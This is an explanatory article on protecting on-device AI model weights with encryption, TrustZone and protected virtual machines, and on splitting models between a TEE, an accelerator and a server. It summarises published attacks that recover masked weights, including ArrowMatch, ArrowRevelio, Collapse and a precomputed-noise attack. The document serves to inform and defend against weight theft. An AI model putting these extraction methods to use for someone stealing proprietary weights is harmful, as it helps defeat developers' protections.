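Every recent iPhone has a random number burned into fuses on its main chip. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on that chip, generates the number during manufacturing and writes it to the fuses itself, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy. An encryption circuit derives keys from this number. Software can use the circuit to encrypt or decrypt data, but even the Secure Enclave's own operating system cannot read those keys.

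Android phones have a similar arrangement. Manufacturers store each device's secrets in write-once fuses that the trusted execution environment (TEE) can read but Android cannot (Google, 2026). Some phones also have StrongBox, a separate tamper-resistant chip with its own processor and memory, which protects keys better against physical attacks. Apps use these keys through Android's Keystore service.

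A developer can build a chain from such a key to a model. Call the phone's hardware-bound key D, the model's key M and the weights W. The phone stores two encrypted items:

A = Encrypt(D, M)

B = Encrypt(M, W)

To run the model, the phone reverses the steps:

M = Decrypt(D, A)

W = Decrypt(M, B)

The developer encrypts the weights with a model key, and each phone encrypts that model key with a device key tied to its own chip. If someone copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted model key to another phone, that phone has a different device key, so it gets the wrong model key and cannot recover the weights. Using two keys saves work because the developer can encrypt several gigabytes of weights once, and each phone has to encrypt only the model key, which is 16 or 32 bytes long. The drawback is that every copy of the model depends on the same model key.

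The developer's server can also require attestation before it sends M. According to Google, Android's signed statement covers the system version, its security patches and whether the owner has unlocked the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. An unlocked bootloader lets the owner install a modified system. Android also ties each key to the system version, so the key stops working if someone reverts the phone to an older version with known flaws.

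All this protects D, but not the decrypted model. Whether an app uses the Keystore to decrypt M or the model, the decrypted weights end up in the app's ordinary memory. The Android Open Source Project warns that keys nobody can extract "don't provide much security if an attacker can use them at will". An attacker needs a working device that passes the developer's checks, but the phone's owner usually has one.

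### TrustZone's two worlds

The phone has to decrypt and use the weights inside the TEE to keep them out of ordinary memory. TrustZone, the usual TEE on Android, divides the processor's work between a normal world and a secure world, and a small program called the secure monitor switches between them. One hardware controller blocks the normal world from protected regions of memory, and another blocks it from peripherals assigned to the secure world, but the secure world can read the normal world's memory.

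Phone makers designed the secure world for small jobs such as checking fingerprints and handling keys. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the secure world's usual memory at 10 to 32 megabytes. A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 8 gigabytes, 250 times the 32-megabyte figure.

Enlarging the secure world is slow. TrustZone's memory controller can protect only a few regions (eight on typical hardware), and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. On a phone that has been running for a while, free memory is scattered in small pieces, so the operating system has to move other apps' data out of the way. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the delay on a development board with 16 gigabytes of memory, half of it in use. Getting 8 gigabytes in one stretch took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary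 request.

Setting the memory aside when the phone starts would avoid the wait, but other apps would lose it permanently. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 gigabytes was using 8.83 gigabytes just after starting up. That left 7.17 gigabytes, which is too little for the 7.5 gigabytes of weights in an 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. When they reserved 8 gigabytes for the secure world on their board, a database running in the normal world handled 43% fewer transactions per second.

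The secure world also has no access to the neural processing unit (NPU), the phone's AI accelerator. Phone makers assign the NPU to the normal world because the camera and other apps need it. A model in the TEE therefore has to run on the main processor. For a 128-token prompt, Wu and colleagues measured 30.06 seconds of calculation on the main processor and 1.94 seconds on the NPU.

Giving the secure world its own NPU driver would mean trusting much more code. *TZ-LLM* estimates that the driver for its test chip and the parts of Linux it needs total more than 60,000 lines, compared with 17,000 for the basic TEE operating system in that experiment. A mistake in any of this code could expose the rest of the phone as well as the model.

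Earlier designs used only the main processor and little memory. T-Slices, one of several that Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe, cuts a model's layers into pieces that fit in the secure world and loads them one at a time, while the other pieces stay encrypted in ordinary memory. This can work for a small image model. But a typical language model uses nearly all its weights for every token it generates, so a device running an 8-gigabyte model would have to decrypt about 8 gigabytes per token. At the speed *TZ-LLM* reports, decryption alone would take 0.9 seconds per token. Other designs put only part of the model in the TEE, which creates different weaknesses.

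### An 8-billion-parameter model inside TrustZone

*TZ-LLM*, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented at EuroSys in April 2026, keeps all the weights in TrustZone and still uses the NPU. As in the chain above, a model key encrypts the model file, and a hardware-protected key encrypts the model key. But here only the TEE can decrypt the model key, and only the program running the model can use it, so the decrypted weights never enter the normal world.

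The researchers first measured a version without their improvements, running an 8-bit Llama-3-8B on an Orange Pi development board. Startup took 11.6 seconds, including 2.3 seconds to initialize the software, up to 4.2 seconds to obtain the memory and 0.9 seconds to decrypt the weights. Reading the file from flash storage took most of the rest. The main processor then took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt (about 380 words) before the model could begin its answer.

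Much of the startup delay is avoidable because the model always uses its layers in the same order. While the chip calculates one layer, it can load the next. If each of n layers takes L seconds to load and C seconds to calculate, doing everything in sequence takes

n × (L + C)

and overlapping the two takes

L + C + (n − 1) × max(L, C).

If a model has 32 layers, and each takes 0.25 seconds to load and 0.4 seconds to calculate, loading each layer during the previous layer's calculation cuts the total from 20.8 seconds to 13.05. The calculation alone would take 12.8 seconds, so loading adds only 0.25 seconds. The real system is harder to schedule because decryption and some of the calculation use the same processor cores. *TZ-LLM* gives priority to any calculation that is ready to run on those cores, and otherwise prepares the weights needed soonest.

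A short prompt leaves less computation to overlap with loading. If C is 0.05 seconds, the total is 8.05 seconds, nearly all of it loading. The system can therefore keep the first layers in secure memory between requests and load the others while those layers run. When other apps need memory, it releases the last layers first, so the protected region grows and shrinks only at one end and stays contiguous, as TrustZone requires.

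The researchers split the NPU driver. The normal world keeps the large part that handles power and scheduling, and the TEE gets about 1,000 lines of code that start a job and detect when it has finished. When a secure job's turn comes, the small driver cuts off the normal world's access to the NPU's controls, then waits for any running job to finish before allowing the NPU to read secure memory. If these steps happened in a different order, a malicious job that was still running could copy the weights out. The small driver also checks that the normal world has not repeated or reordered secure jobs.

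The researchers tested four models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of realistic tasks:

| Compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The simple TEE version | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model that also loads from flash | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on two sets of tasks; an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on the set with short prompts | 1.3–4.9% slower |

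The second row, which people usually quote, is the right comparison for a phone that loads the model afresh for each request. But if the phone would otherwise keep its assistant in memory, users will notice the difference on short questions. The test also wasn't run on a phone. A phone with a faster NPU would finish its calculations sooner, leaving less time for loading to overlap with them, so the percentages could be worse unless its storage were faster too.

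The method also works less well for models that choose among groups of weights as they run. It relies on knowing which weights come next, so for these models it loads every group. Apple's largest on-device model works this way and would lose much of the benefit of its design.

A design by Wu and colleagues, at the same university, doesn't need one unbroken stretch of memory. It places a small monitor beneath the normal operating system. The operating system can still assign and reclaim individual pages of memory (small blocks, typically 4 kilobytes), but it cannot read the model's pages. In their tests on a different development board, the first token arrived on average 2.44 times as fast as with a TrustZone design that already had overlapped loading and a secure NPU.

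*TZ-LLM* considers protecting individual memory pages but rejects the idea because it slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and up to 9.8%, even when nobody was using the model. To avoid this slowdown, Wu and colleagues switch the protection off when no secure model is running. In their tests, ordinary apps kept 97.2% of their usual performance. Neither system is a product, but together they show that speed is no longer a good reason to rule out running a whole language model in a phone's TEE.

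### Attacks that remain

Both designs protect against an attacker who controls the operating system, but not against one who reads TrustZone's unencrypted data directly from the memory chips. One method is a cold-boot attack, which reads what remains in memory shortly after the power goes off. This weakness matters most for machines that an enemy or a competitor can take to a laboratory.

Both also exclude side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its timing. The normal world can see how much memory *TZ-LLM* requests for each group of weights and how long each NPU job takes. The researchers say this might reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights, and that they know of no public case in which a side channel revealed the weights of a language model on a device. If the model was adapted from a public one, its structure is probably already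 known.

A TEE does not prevent imitation by queries either, though the developer can build a limit on questions into the TEE program.

The TEE's own software is a more immediate concern. Over the past decade, researchers have repeatedly found exploitable flaws in TrustZone systems on real phones, including Qualcomm's and Samsung's, and have sometimes extracted keys that were never supposed to leave the hardware. *Towards Trustworthy TrustZone-Assisted TEEs* (2024), a doctoral thesis, is about this problem. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws, so not every current phone is open to attack, but an owner who wants the weights can buy an old model or put off installing updates. A developer should therefore use attestation to refuse the model to phones without recent patches, even though this excludes some honest customers.

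Adding a language model to the TEE gives attackers more code to examine for flaws. The security of *TZ-LLM* depends on the software that runs the model, a modified version of the open-source program llama.cpp, which has to process prompts written by the attacker. *TZ-LLM* limits the possible damage by changing only about 100 lines of the TEE's operating system and running the new NPU driver without special privileges. A flaw in the modified llama.cpp could still expose the weights, but not the memory of other programs in the TEE.

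### Who can install code in the TEE

Most app developers could not install a system like this even if it were finished. Farina, Della Corte and colleagues (2026) explain in *AnBridge* that device makers are reluctant to open TrustZone to outsiders because a flaw in one program there can endanger everything outside it. The few programs they accept must first pass their own tests. A phone maker could put its own assistant in TrustZone, but the developer of a photo app would need the maker's agreement, and probably a separate one for each brand.

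Google's alternative is the protected virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* describes a protected one as isolated from Android even if an attacker has taken over Android. Google's version depends on pKVM, a small hypervisor that runs beneath Android. Moon and colleagues explain that pKVM records whether each page of memory belongs to Android or to a virtual machine. Android can take a page back, but only after pKVM erases it. A program in a protected virtual machine cannot control the rest of the phone, so letting outsiders run code there is less risky than letting them run it in TrustZone.

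Each virtual machine also has a 32-byte secret that Android cannot see. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework API*, Android 14 derives this secret from a random value specific to the device, the system software, the code in the virtual machine and some of its settings. If an attacker changes the code so that it leaks the weights, the altered machine gets a different secret and cannot decrypt the files that the original stored. A legitimate update to the code also changes the secret, so the app has to create a new virtual machine and load the model into it again.

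Farina and colleagues tried this with two small models on a Pixel 7 Pro. The virtual machine proved to the developer's server which code it was running, received the key, and decrypted the model inside its own memory. A 146-kilobyte model that recognizes food took 2.6 milliseconds per picture, compared with 2.5 without protection. A 26-megabyte model that checks comments took 410 milliseconds instead of 407. Loading the larger model for the first time took 765 milliseconds instead of 207, because the virtual machine also copied it to an encrypted disk.

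Neither model needed an accelerator, but a language model would, and Farina and colleagues describe secure, efficient access to a graphics chip as a remaining challenge. Moon and colleagues had already connected a protected virtual machine to the NPU on a Rockchip board, with almost no loss of speed on the object-detection and text-understanding models they tested. They had to modify pKVM, which an app developer cannot do on customers' phones. The chip also needs hardware that restricts which memory the NPU can reach, and a way to reset the NPU between users.

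Another obstacle is that apps people install themselves cannot create these virtual machines, except on a phone set up for development. According to the Android Open Source Project, only privileged system apps could create them in Android 14, and Android 15 extended this to all preinstalled apps. Farina and colleagues found no example apps that used the system, and the official documentation described only one use, compiling system code in isolation.

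Google intends to use protected virtual machines for AI. In August, *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level* (2025) announced that pKVM had passed a demanding evaluation by the testing company Dekra. The evaluation covers resistance to skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. Google also said that many of the TEEs in use had no formal certification or only a lower level, and that Android manufacturers would in future have to meet the higher standard for some security functions. Its example of an AI use was a model that works with very personal data. The aim there is to protect the user's privacy, but the same isolation can protect the developer's weights. Moon and colleagues say pKVM is not designed to stop someone with physical access to the hardware.

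### Newer chips and shipped products

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is meant to provide this kind of isolation in hardware. It adds a third world, the realm world, for virtual machines whose memory neither the ordinary operating system nor TrustZone's secure world can read. *TZ-LLM* names CCA as a future defense against attackers who read memory directly, because it supports memory encryption. In early 2025 Moon and colleagues wrote that no hardware with CCA was available, and *TZ-LLM* says phones still lacked such hardware. Android's definition of a protected virtual machine already includes ones that run in the realm world, so work on today's protected virtual machines may carry over to CCA.

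Apple's current products have some of the necessary hardware. The Secure Enclave encrypts its memory with a new random key each time the device starts, and it detects tampering. Since the A14 and M1 chips, the main Neural Engine, Apple's AI accelerator, has had a secure mode. A hardware controller switches the engine between ordinary and Secure Enclave tasks and resets it at each switch, which is close to what the researchers in Shanghai had to build in software. But Apple describes this mode only for recognizing faces, eyes and fingerprints. Nothing suggests that app developers can use it, or that Apple runs its own language model there.

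Qualcomm's phone chips and Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are common in robots and drones, also use Arm processors with TrustZone. *TZ-LLM* examines Qualcomm's open-source NPU driver and concludes that a small secure part could be extracted from it too, but the paper's system was built only for Rockchip. There appears to be no public account of Qualcomm or Nvidia offering a ready-made way to run a language model inside the TEE using these chips' accelerators.

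No large vendor appears to have announced a shipped language model that runs entirely in a device's TEE. In 2026, Huang, Zheng and colleagues listed the lack of widely adopted software for this as an open problem. The AICore rules that keep other apps away from Gemini Nano apply only within the operating system. A vendor could be using a TEE without saying so, but it would have little reason to hide a feature that customers might value.

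An independent developer in 2026 can therefore encrypt the model with a hardware-bound key and refuse to send the model to phones that fail attestation, but should assume that a determined owner can read the weights while the app is running. A phone maker can do more to protect the weights because it controls the hypervisor, the NPU driver and the list of preinstalled apps. A developer who needs that protection would have to persuade a phone maker to preinstall the model, or keep the most valuable part of the model off the phone.

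## Splitting a model between secure hardware, the device and the cloud

Partitioning means running some parts of a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) or the cloud and the rest on untrusted hardware. It lets a developer use a device's graphics chip or AI accelerator without putting the whole model inside the TEE. Researchers have published more than a dozen such designs. Other researchers have broken most of the fast ones, including several at once in September 2026.

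### What stays in the TEE

In a language model, multiplication by the weights makes up about 66% of all operations, and the multiplications that compare tokens with each other make up about 25%, according to *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The remaining steps take less than 8%. A typical split keeps these remaining steps in the TEE and sends the multiplications to the accelerator. The accelerator is in the normal world, where the device's owner can read everything, so the design masks the weights first.

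Let X be a layer's input, written as a row of numbers, and W its table of private weights, in which each column produces one output. The scheme has three steps:

1. The TEE releases masked weights, O(W), to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator calculates X·O(W) and returns the result.
3. The TEE removes the effect of the mask, which leaves XW, and continues with the next step of the model.

The mask has to be cheap to remove. Adding a random number to every weight would hide W very well, but if R is the table of random numbers, the TEE would have to calculate XR and subtract it. That takes as many multiplications as XW, so the TEE might as well have done the layer itself. Designers therefore use masks with a simple structure. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* shows that the weight masks in seven published designs are all built from four basic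 ones:

| Mask | What the accelerator gets | How the TEE recovers XW | Multiplications or divisions in the TEE, per token, for a layer of width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting columns | W with its columns in a secret order | Puts the outputs back in order | None |
| Scaling columns | W with each column multiplied by a secret number | Divides each output by its number | 4,096 |
| Adding a sparse matrix | W + S, where S is almost entirely zeros | Subtracts XS | About 168,000 if 1% of S is not zero |
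| Adding a low-rank matrix | W + ABᵀ, where A and B are tall, narrow tables | Subtracts (XA)Bᵀ | 131,072 at rank 16 |

The last figure shows why the bargain is attractive. For one token, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

multiplications to calculate XW. The low-rank mask ABᵀ also fills a table of that size, but A and B have only 16 columns each. The TEE multiplies X by A, which gives 16 numbers, and then multiplies those by Bᵀ:

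4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072.

That is 128 times fewer than the layer itself.

The real saving is much smaller, because the data has to travel back and forth. Wang and colleagues timed GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a PC with SGX, Intel's TEE. Processing an input took 23.3 seconds with the whole model in the TEE and 6.4 seconds with their split. The graphics chip accounted for only 16% of the split's running time, while masking and unmasking took 41%. Most tests of these designs used PCs like this one, so the timings are weak evidence of how fast the designs would run on phones.

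### Early splits and the public base model

Slalom (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) established the basic arrangement. It disguised the user's data and checked the graphics chip's results, but left the weights readable. Later designs adapted it to protect the model.

Some designs hid part of the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and left the rest exposed. DarkneTZ (2020) put the last layers in the TEE, Serdab put the first layers there, and a design known as Magnitude put the largest 1% of the weights there. SOTER hid a random fifth of the layers and multiplied the others by secret numbers. ShadowNet kept the non-linear steps in the TEE and released the other layers with their weights permuted and scaled. These designs relied on the assumption that the exposed part was of little use without the hidden part.

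Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested that assumption on these five designs. Developers often fine-tune a public base model on private data, and the attacker can download the same base. The researchers replaced the hidden parts of each model with parts of the public one, then trained the result on answers from the protected model, using less than 1% as many examples as its training set. The resulting copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, in which the TEE hides the whole model and the attacker has only the public base and the answers. With no protection, they were 4.24 times as accurate. Hiding more layers helped, but the amount needed differed so much between models and datasets that a developer would have to find it by experiment each time.

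Zhang and colleagues attributed the weakness to splitting the model after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so a later split can't cleanly separate the private ones. Their own design, TEESlice, splits the model before training. It leaves the public model unchanged on the graphics chip, adds small private slices, trains only those and prunes them until they fit in the TEE. An attacker who records the exposed weights gets only the public model, which anyone can download. In the researchers' tests, TEESlice was as secure as putting the whole model in the TEE, had about a tenth of the overhead of the other splits and lost no accuracy.

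*TZ-LLM*, the 2026 paper on running a whole language model in TrustZone, criticizes TEESlice for requiring changes to the model and still leaving some parameters outside the secure hardware. The changes are a real drawback, since a developer has to plan for the split before training. Leaving public parameters outside seems harmless, but the data that the private slices exchange with the exposed part needs its own protection.

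### Why permuting and scaling fail

Researchers kept looking for masks after TEESlice, because developers wanted to protect models they had already trained. TransLinkGuard (2024) permuted columns. TSQP (2025) scaled them, and also trained the private model to be less like its public base. Phones usually run compressed models. TSQP worked with these, and pointed out that earlier masks did not.

A small example shows what such masks leave exposed. Suppose a layer of the public model has two columns,

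(4, 3) and (−3, 4),

and private fine-tuning changes them to

(4.1, 3) and (−3, 4.2).

The developer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0.5, then swaps them. The accelerator receives

(−1.5, 2.1) and (8.2, 6).

These look nothing like the originals, but each still points in almost the same direction as the public column it came from. The cosine of the angle between two columns measures this. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

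| Released column | Cosine with (4, 3) | Cosine with (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, 2.1) | 0.023 | 0.9997 |
| (8.2, 6) | 0.9999 | −0.012 |

The attacker now knows the original order. To undo the scaling, they shrink (8.2, 6) to the length of the matching public column, which gives about (4.03, 2.95). This has exactly the same direction as the private column (4.1, 3), and its length is off by less than 2%. A little training corrects the remaining errors in length.

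Wang and colleagues call this attack ArrowMatch. Matching is easier in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of columns, because unrelated columns in so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In the models they measured, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between a private column and its public original averaged 0.0006, while the next-closest public column was at 0.80. ArrowMatch restored more than 99% of columns to their original positions.

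ArrowMatch was tested on five designs, including SOTER, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard and TSQP. On BERT, a small language model, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, an attacker with the unmasked weights reached 91.9% accuracy. ArrowMatch reached 90.4% to 91.7%, depending on the design, while the black-box baseline was 55.3%. TSQP's extra training helped more on a task of recognizing food in pictures, where it limited the attacker's surrogate model to 81.8%, compared with 91.5% for the unmasked weights, but this was still far above the black-box baseline of 36.3%. TSQP could not move the private model much further from its base model without making it perform worse.

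### Masks that change direction

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak as a replacement. It mixes the private columns into one secret column v, adds a different multiple of v to each column to change its direction, and then permutes the columns. The TEE can undo this using only the product Xv and some scaling and reordering. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch's accuracy was on average only 1.10 times that of the black-box baseline.

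They also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that underlies many modern encryption schemes. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that they had the argument backwards. Proving the claim requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. The ArrowCloak paper showed only that its own equation can be written in a similar form, which does not prove that the equation is hard to solve, because an easy problem can often be written as a special case of a hard one.

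The flaw in the proof did not by itself reveal the weights, so Liu and colleagues devised an attack, ArrowRevelio. Every column carries a multiple of the same vector v, so v's direction stands out when the attacker analyzes all the columns together. Suppose v affected only the third number in each column. The attacker could ignore those numbers and match columns on the rest. In reality v points in an arbitrary direction, but the attacker can find it with a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, and remove it in the same way.

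ArrowRevelio needs only the public base and one copy of the masked weights, with no queries to the model and no task data. It matched at least 99.92% of the columns across six combinations of model and task. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

A developer could add more secret directions, which raises the rank of the mask. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT. At rank 64, the stolen copy still agreed with the original on 95.5% of film reviews. At rank 512, agreement fell to 48%, no better than guessing between two answers, although the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns. But BERT's layers are only 768 wide, so the TEE would need more multiplications to remove a rank-512 mask from a square layer (2 × 768 × 512 = 786,432 per token) than to calculate the layer itself (768 × 768 = 589,824).

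LoRO, which Xiong, Sun and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, relies on the low-rank mask alone. The mask changes every weight, and LoRO reuses a few factors across layers to save secure memory. The *LoRO* paper reports that stealing attacks reached 0.94 times the baseline's accuracy. It also reports that the model took 1.49 times as long to run, while running the whole model in a TEE took 112 times as long.

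*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) relies less on masks and keeps more of the model in SGX, including any adapters. In its tests, a LLaMA-2 model cut down to four layers produced 8.4 tokens a second, compared with 1.8 for the TEE alone and 17.4 for an unprotected graphics chip. How much of the work leaves the TEE is unclear. The abstract describes the graphics chip doing matrix multiplications on encrypted data, but the paper's list of components puts the main weight layers in SGX and gives the chip only lighter steps. The security test covered an attacker with ordinary user access who tries to imitate the model by querying it. It did not cover a device owner who records what crosses between the TEE and the graphics chip.

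### Collapse

The four masks can also be combined. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* proves that any affordable combination of them, in any order, comes down to

O(W) = (W + S + L) D Π

where S is a sparse matrix, L a low-rank one, D scales the columns and Π permutes them. An attack that defeats this formula defeats every design built only from these masks. The researchers, at Tsinghua University, published such an attack in September 2026 and named it Collapse.

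Many designs change their masks regularly so that an attacker cannot study one for long. Collapse exploits this precaution, because the device's owner can record each masked version of the same weights.

The attacker first works out which columns in one recording correspond to which in another. For example, the attacker might take 32 columns from each of two recordings masked at rank 2. If both groups come from the same 32 private columns, the 64 released columns contain only 36 independent directions, 32 from the weights and 2 from each mask. Each mismatched column adds another direction. By swapping columns and counting the independent directions again, the attacker finds the matching groups and then the matching pairs.

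After lining up four recordings, the attacker can isolate the low-rank masks and subtract them. The attacker then uses the public base to recover the columns' original order and approximate lengths. The sparse mask probably altered any weights that differ unusually from the public values, so the attacker replaces those weights with the public values. Training on a small amount of task data repairs the remaining errors.

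The table shows the percentage of correct answers in some of the tests. The "unmasked copy" is the protected model itself, after the same small amount of extra training as the attacker's surrogate. ViT is an image model, and Qwen2.5 is a family of language models. In CIFAR-100, the model sorts pictures into 100 classes. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2, it classifies film reviews.

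| Model and task | Unmasked copy | Surrogate, against ArrowCloak | Surrogate, against all four masks | Black-box baseline | Surrogate, against the new masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 90.6 | 68.4 | 53.4 |
| BERT, MNLI | 84.7 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 35.9 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 51.2 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 91.4 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
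| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 94.9 | 69.5 | 64.0 |
| Average of all tests | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 62.5 | 62.2 |

The surrogate came within three points of the unmasked copy in all ten tests, both against ArrowCloak and against the four masks together. The averages against LoRO, TSQP and TransLinkGuard were between 90.5% and 90.6%. NNSplitter, which alters very few weights, gave no better protection.

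An attacker who trained the masked weights without removing the masks averaged only about 40%, worse than an attacker who started from the public base model. Designers had often used this naive attack to show that their masks worked.

The researchers reproduced only the weight masking from each design and ran each test in the table once. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and all the tasks had a fixed set of answers, so the researchers did not test whether the surrogates could hold a conversation. These limits give developers little reason to trust the designs, because the attack exploits the structure of the masks, which does not depend on the task.

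Changing the masks more often can help the attacker by providing more recordings to compare. Keeping the same mask forever prevents the comparisons that Collapse relies on, but ArrowRevelio needs only one recording.

### The new masks

The Tsinghua researchers also propose two stronger masks. One makes each released column a blend of two private columns, so that no column keeps its own direction. The other blends the rows as well and adjusts the input to match. Used together with the additive masks, they took about as long as ArrowCloak in a prototype, at 903 milliseconds for one block of BERT compared with 923. (The graphics chip needed only about 5 milliseconds of that. The prototype was written in Python and spent nearly all its time masking, unmasking and moving data.)

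Collapse averaged 62.2% against these masks, level with the black-box baseline. The researchers caution that they did not adapt the attack to the new masks and do not claim general security. ArrowCloak also looked close to the baseline when its designers tested it against ArrowMatch, the attack they had built it to stop.

The average also hides some leakage. On film reviews, the surrogate of the smaller Qwen model scored 66.9%, nearly 16 points above the baseline, so the masked weights probably still helped the attacker. Scores well below the baseline, such as BERT's 35.9%, don't indicate extra protection, because an attacker would start from the public model instead.

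GroupCover, a 2024 design, blends larger groups of columns, but undoing this takes the TEE far more work. It also groups columns by how close they are to each other, and an attacker may be able to guess these groups from the public base model. *SLIM*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same trade-off across the field, with schemes being either slow or insecure. Its own design is meant to avoid that trade-off, but independent researchers will need to test it.

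### What the attacker has to know

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all assume that the attacker knows the public base model. This is usually realistic, because tools exist for identifying a model's base and many developers name it themselves. ArrowMatch and Collapse also assume that the attacker has some task data, which they can collect by querying the device. None of the three requires breaking into the TEE.

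A model trained from scratch has no public base, so the attacker cannot match its columns to anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that even simple masks may be adequate in that case. Collapse's earlier stages would still work, because it uses the public base only in its last stage. By then the attacker has removed the low-rank masks and has the private columns in an unknown order, with unknown lengths and a few altered entries. The paper does not test whether an attacker could recover the weights from those columns without a public base.

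Another attack needs no public base model and exploits the way some designs hide a layer's input. They must hide it because anyone who can choose the input and see the true output can work out the weights. The TEE adds random noise m to the input X, and the accelerator returns (X + m)W. The TEE then has to compute mW and subtract it, which again takes as much computation as the layer. To save time, a design can prepare a few noise vectors and their products with W in advance, then combine them in new proportions for every input.

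*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that this lets an attacker recover the secret order of the weights. If there were only one noise vector, an attacker could submit an input of all zeros, get back a multiple of that vector, and use its direction to filter the noise out of everything the TEE sent afterwards. With ten vectors, the attacker needs about ten such queries. They then submit inputs that are zero except for a single 1, filter out the noise and see where the 1 has moved, which reveals the order of the weights.

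In a simulation of a design like TransLinkGuard, the attack took 6.2 minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The copy is exact and runs at full speed because it doesn't need the TEE. Using more noise vectors lengthens the attack only in proportion to their number.

Generating fresh noise for every input would prevent it, but would make the model much slower to respond. With a 128-token prompt, Saini and colleagues measured a wait of 187 seconds for the first word of the answer with fresh noise, compared with 3.6 seconds with noise prepared in advance. A developer with a model trained from scratch should therefore ask how a product generates its noise before asking which masks it uses on the weights.

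For a model fine-tuned from a public base, a split like TEESlice is safer because it never releases private weights in any form. Its traffic still needs noise that an attacker cannot filter out. *TZ-LLM* weakens the case for any split on a phone by showing an alternative, although few developers can install such a system.

### Keeping part of the model on a server

The secure part can also be on the developer's server, where the device's owner cannot open the chip or exploit a flaw in an old TEE. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a design from Microsoft, splits selected tables of weights this way. It uses singular value decomposition to break each table into a sum of simple pieces, a few of which carry much of the information. The server keeps those few, and the device gets the rest and does most of the calculation. The server and the device must both take part every time the model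 runs.

The attacker in this design owns the device, fully controls it for as long as they like, and can query the server. Refael and colleagues report that the part of the model on the device is nearly useless alone, and that fine-tuning restores only some of its ability. If fine-tuning restores too much, the developer can move more of the model to the server.

If the server returned plain results for its share of a layer, the device's owner could work out the server's weights by choosing the right inputs. SLIP therefore adds noise to what the server sends. Its security standard is that the exchange should reveal nothing to the device that querying the finished model would not. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the formal definitions and covers devices that deliberately return false results. An attacker can still query the model and use its answers to build an imitation, but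 the server can count the queries and cut off an account.

The guarantee depends on using each piece of noise once. Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the designs that subtract a correction prepared in advance. Calculating each correction takes the same multiplication that the server was meant to offload to the device, so the server can do the work at a quieter time but cannot avoid it. Blending a few stored corrections would take less computation but would risk the flaw that Saini and colleagues found.

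In SLIP, the server receives the same input as the device, so the design gives up privacy, one of the main reasons for running a model locally. A company that promises users that their text never leaves the phone cannot use the design as published.

Delay is another problem, because each layer needs the result of the one before. If a design split 32 layers and each exchange with the server took 20 milliseconds, the exchanges alone would add 0.64 seconds per token, or more than a minute for a 100-token answer. Refael and colleagues report little effect on speed, but to keep the delay that small, a developer would have to split only a few layers or place the server close to the users.

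A model split between the device and the cloud cannot run without a connection. The developer can therefore make the weights on a stolen device nearly worthless by refusing to serve it, which no other on-device protection allows. However, the design cannot be used for products that have to work offline, unless the developer also ships a smaller fallback model and accepts that its weights are exposed.

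## Protecting models in cars, robots and weapons that can be captured

Drones and missiles often have to work without a connection, so their makers cannot keep part of the model on a server. Enemies also capture them. Cars are easier to keep connected, but a rival can buy one and take it apart, or get just its computer from a scrapyard. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) treats both a car's owner and an analyst with a spare unit as having unlimited time.

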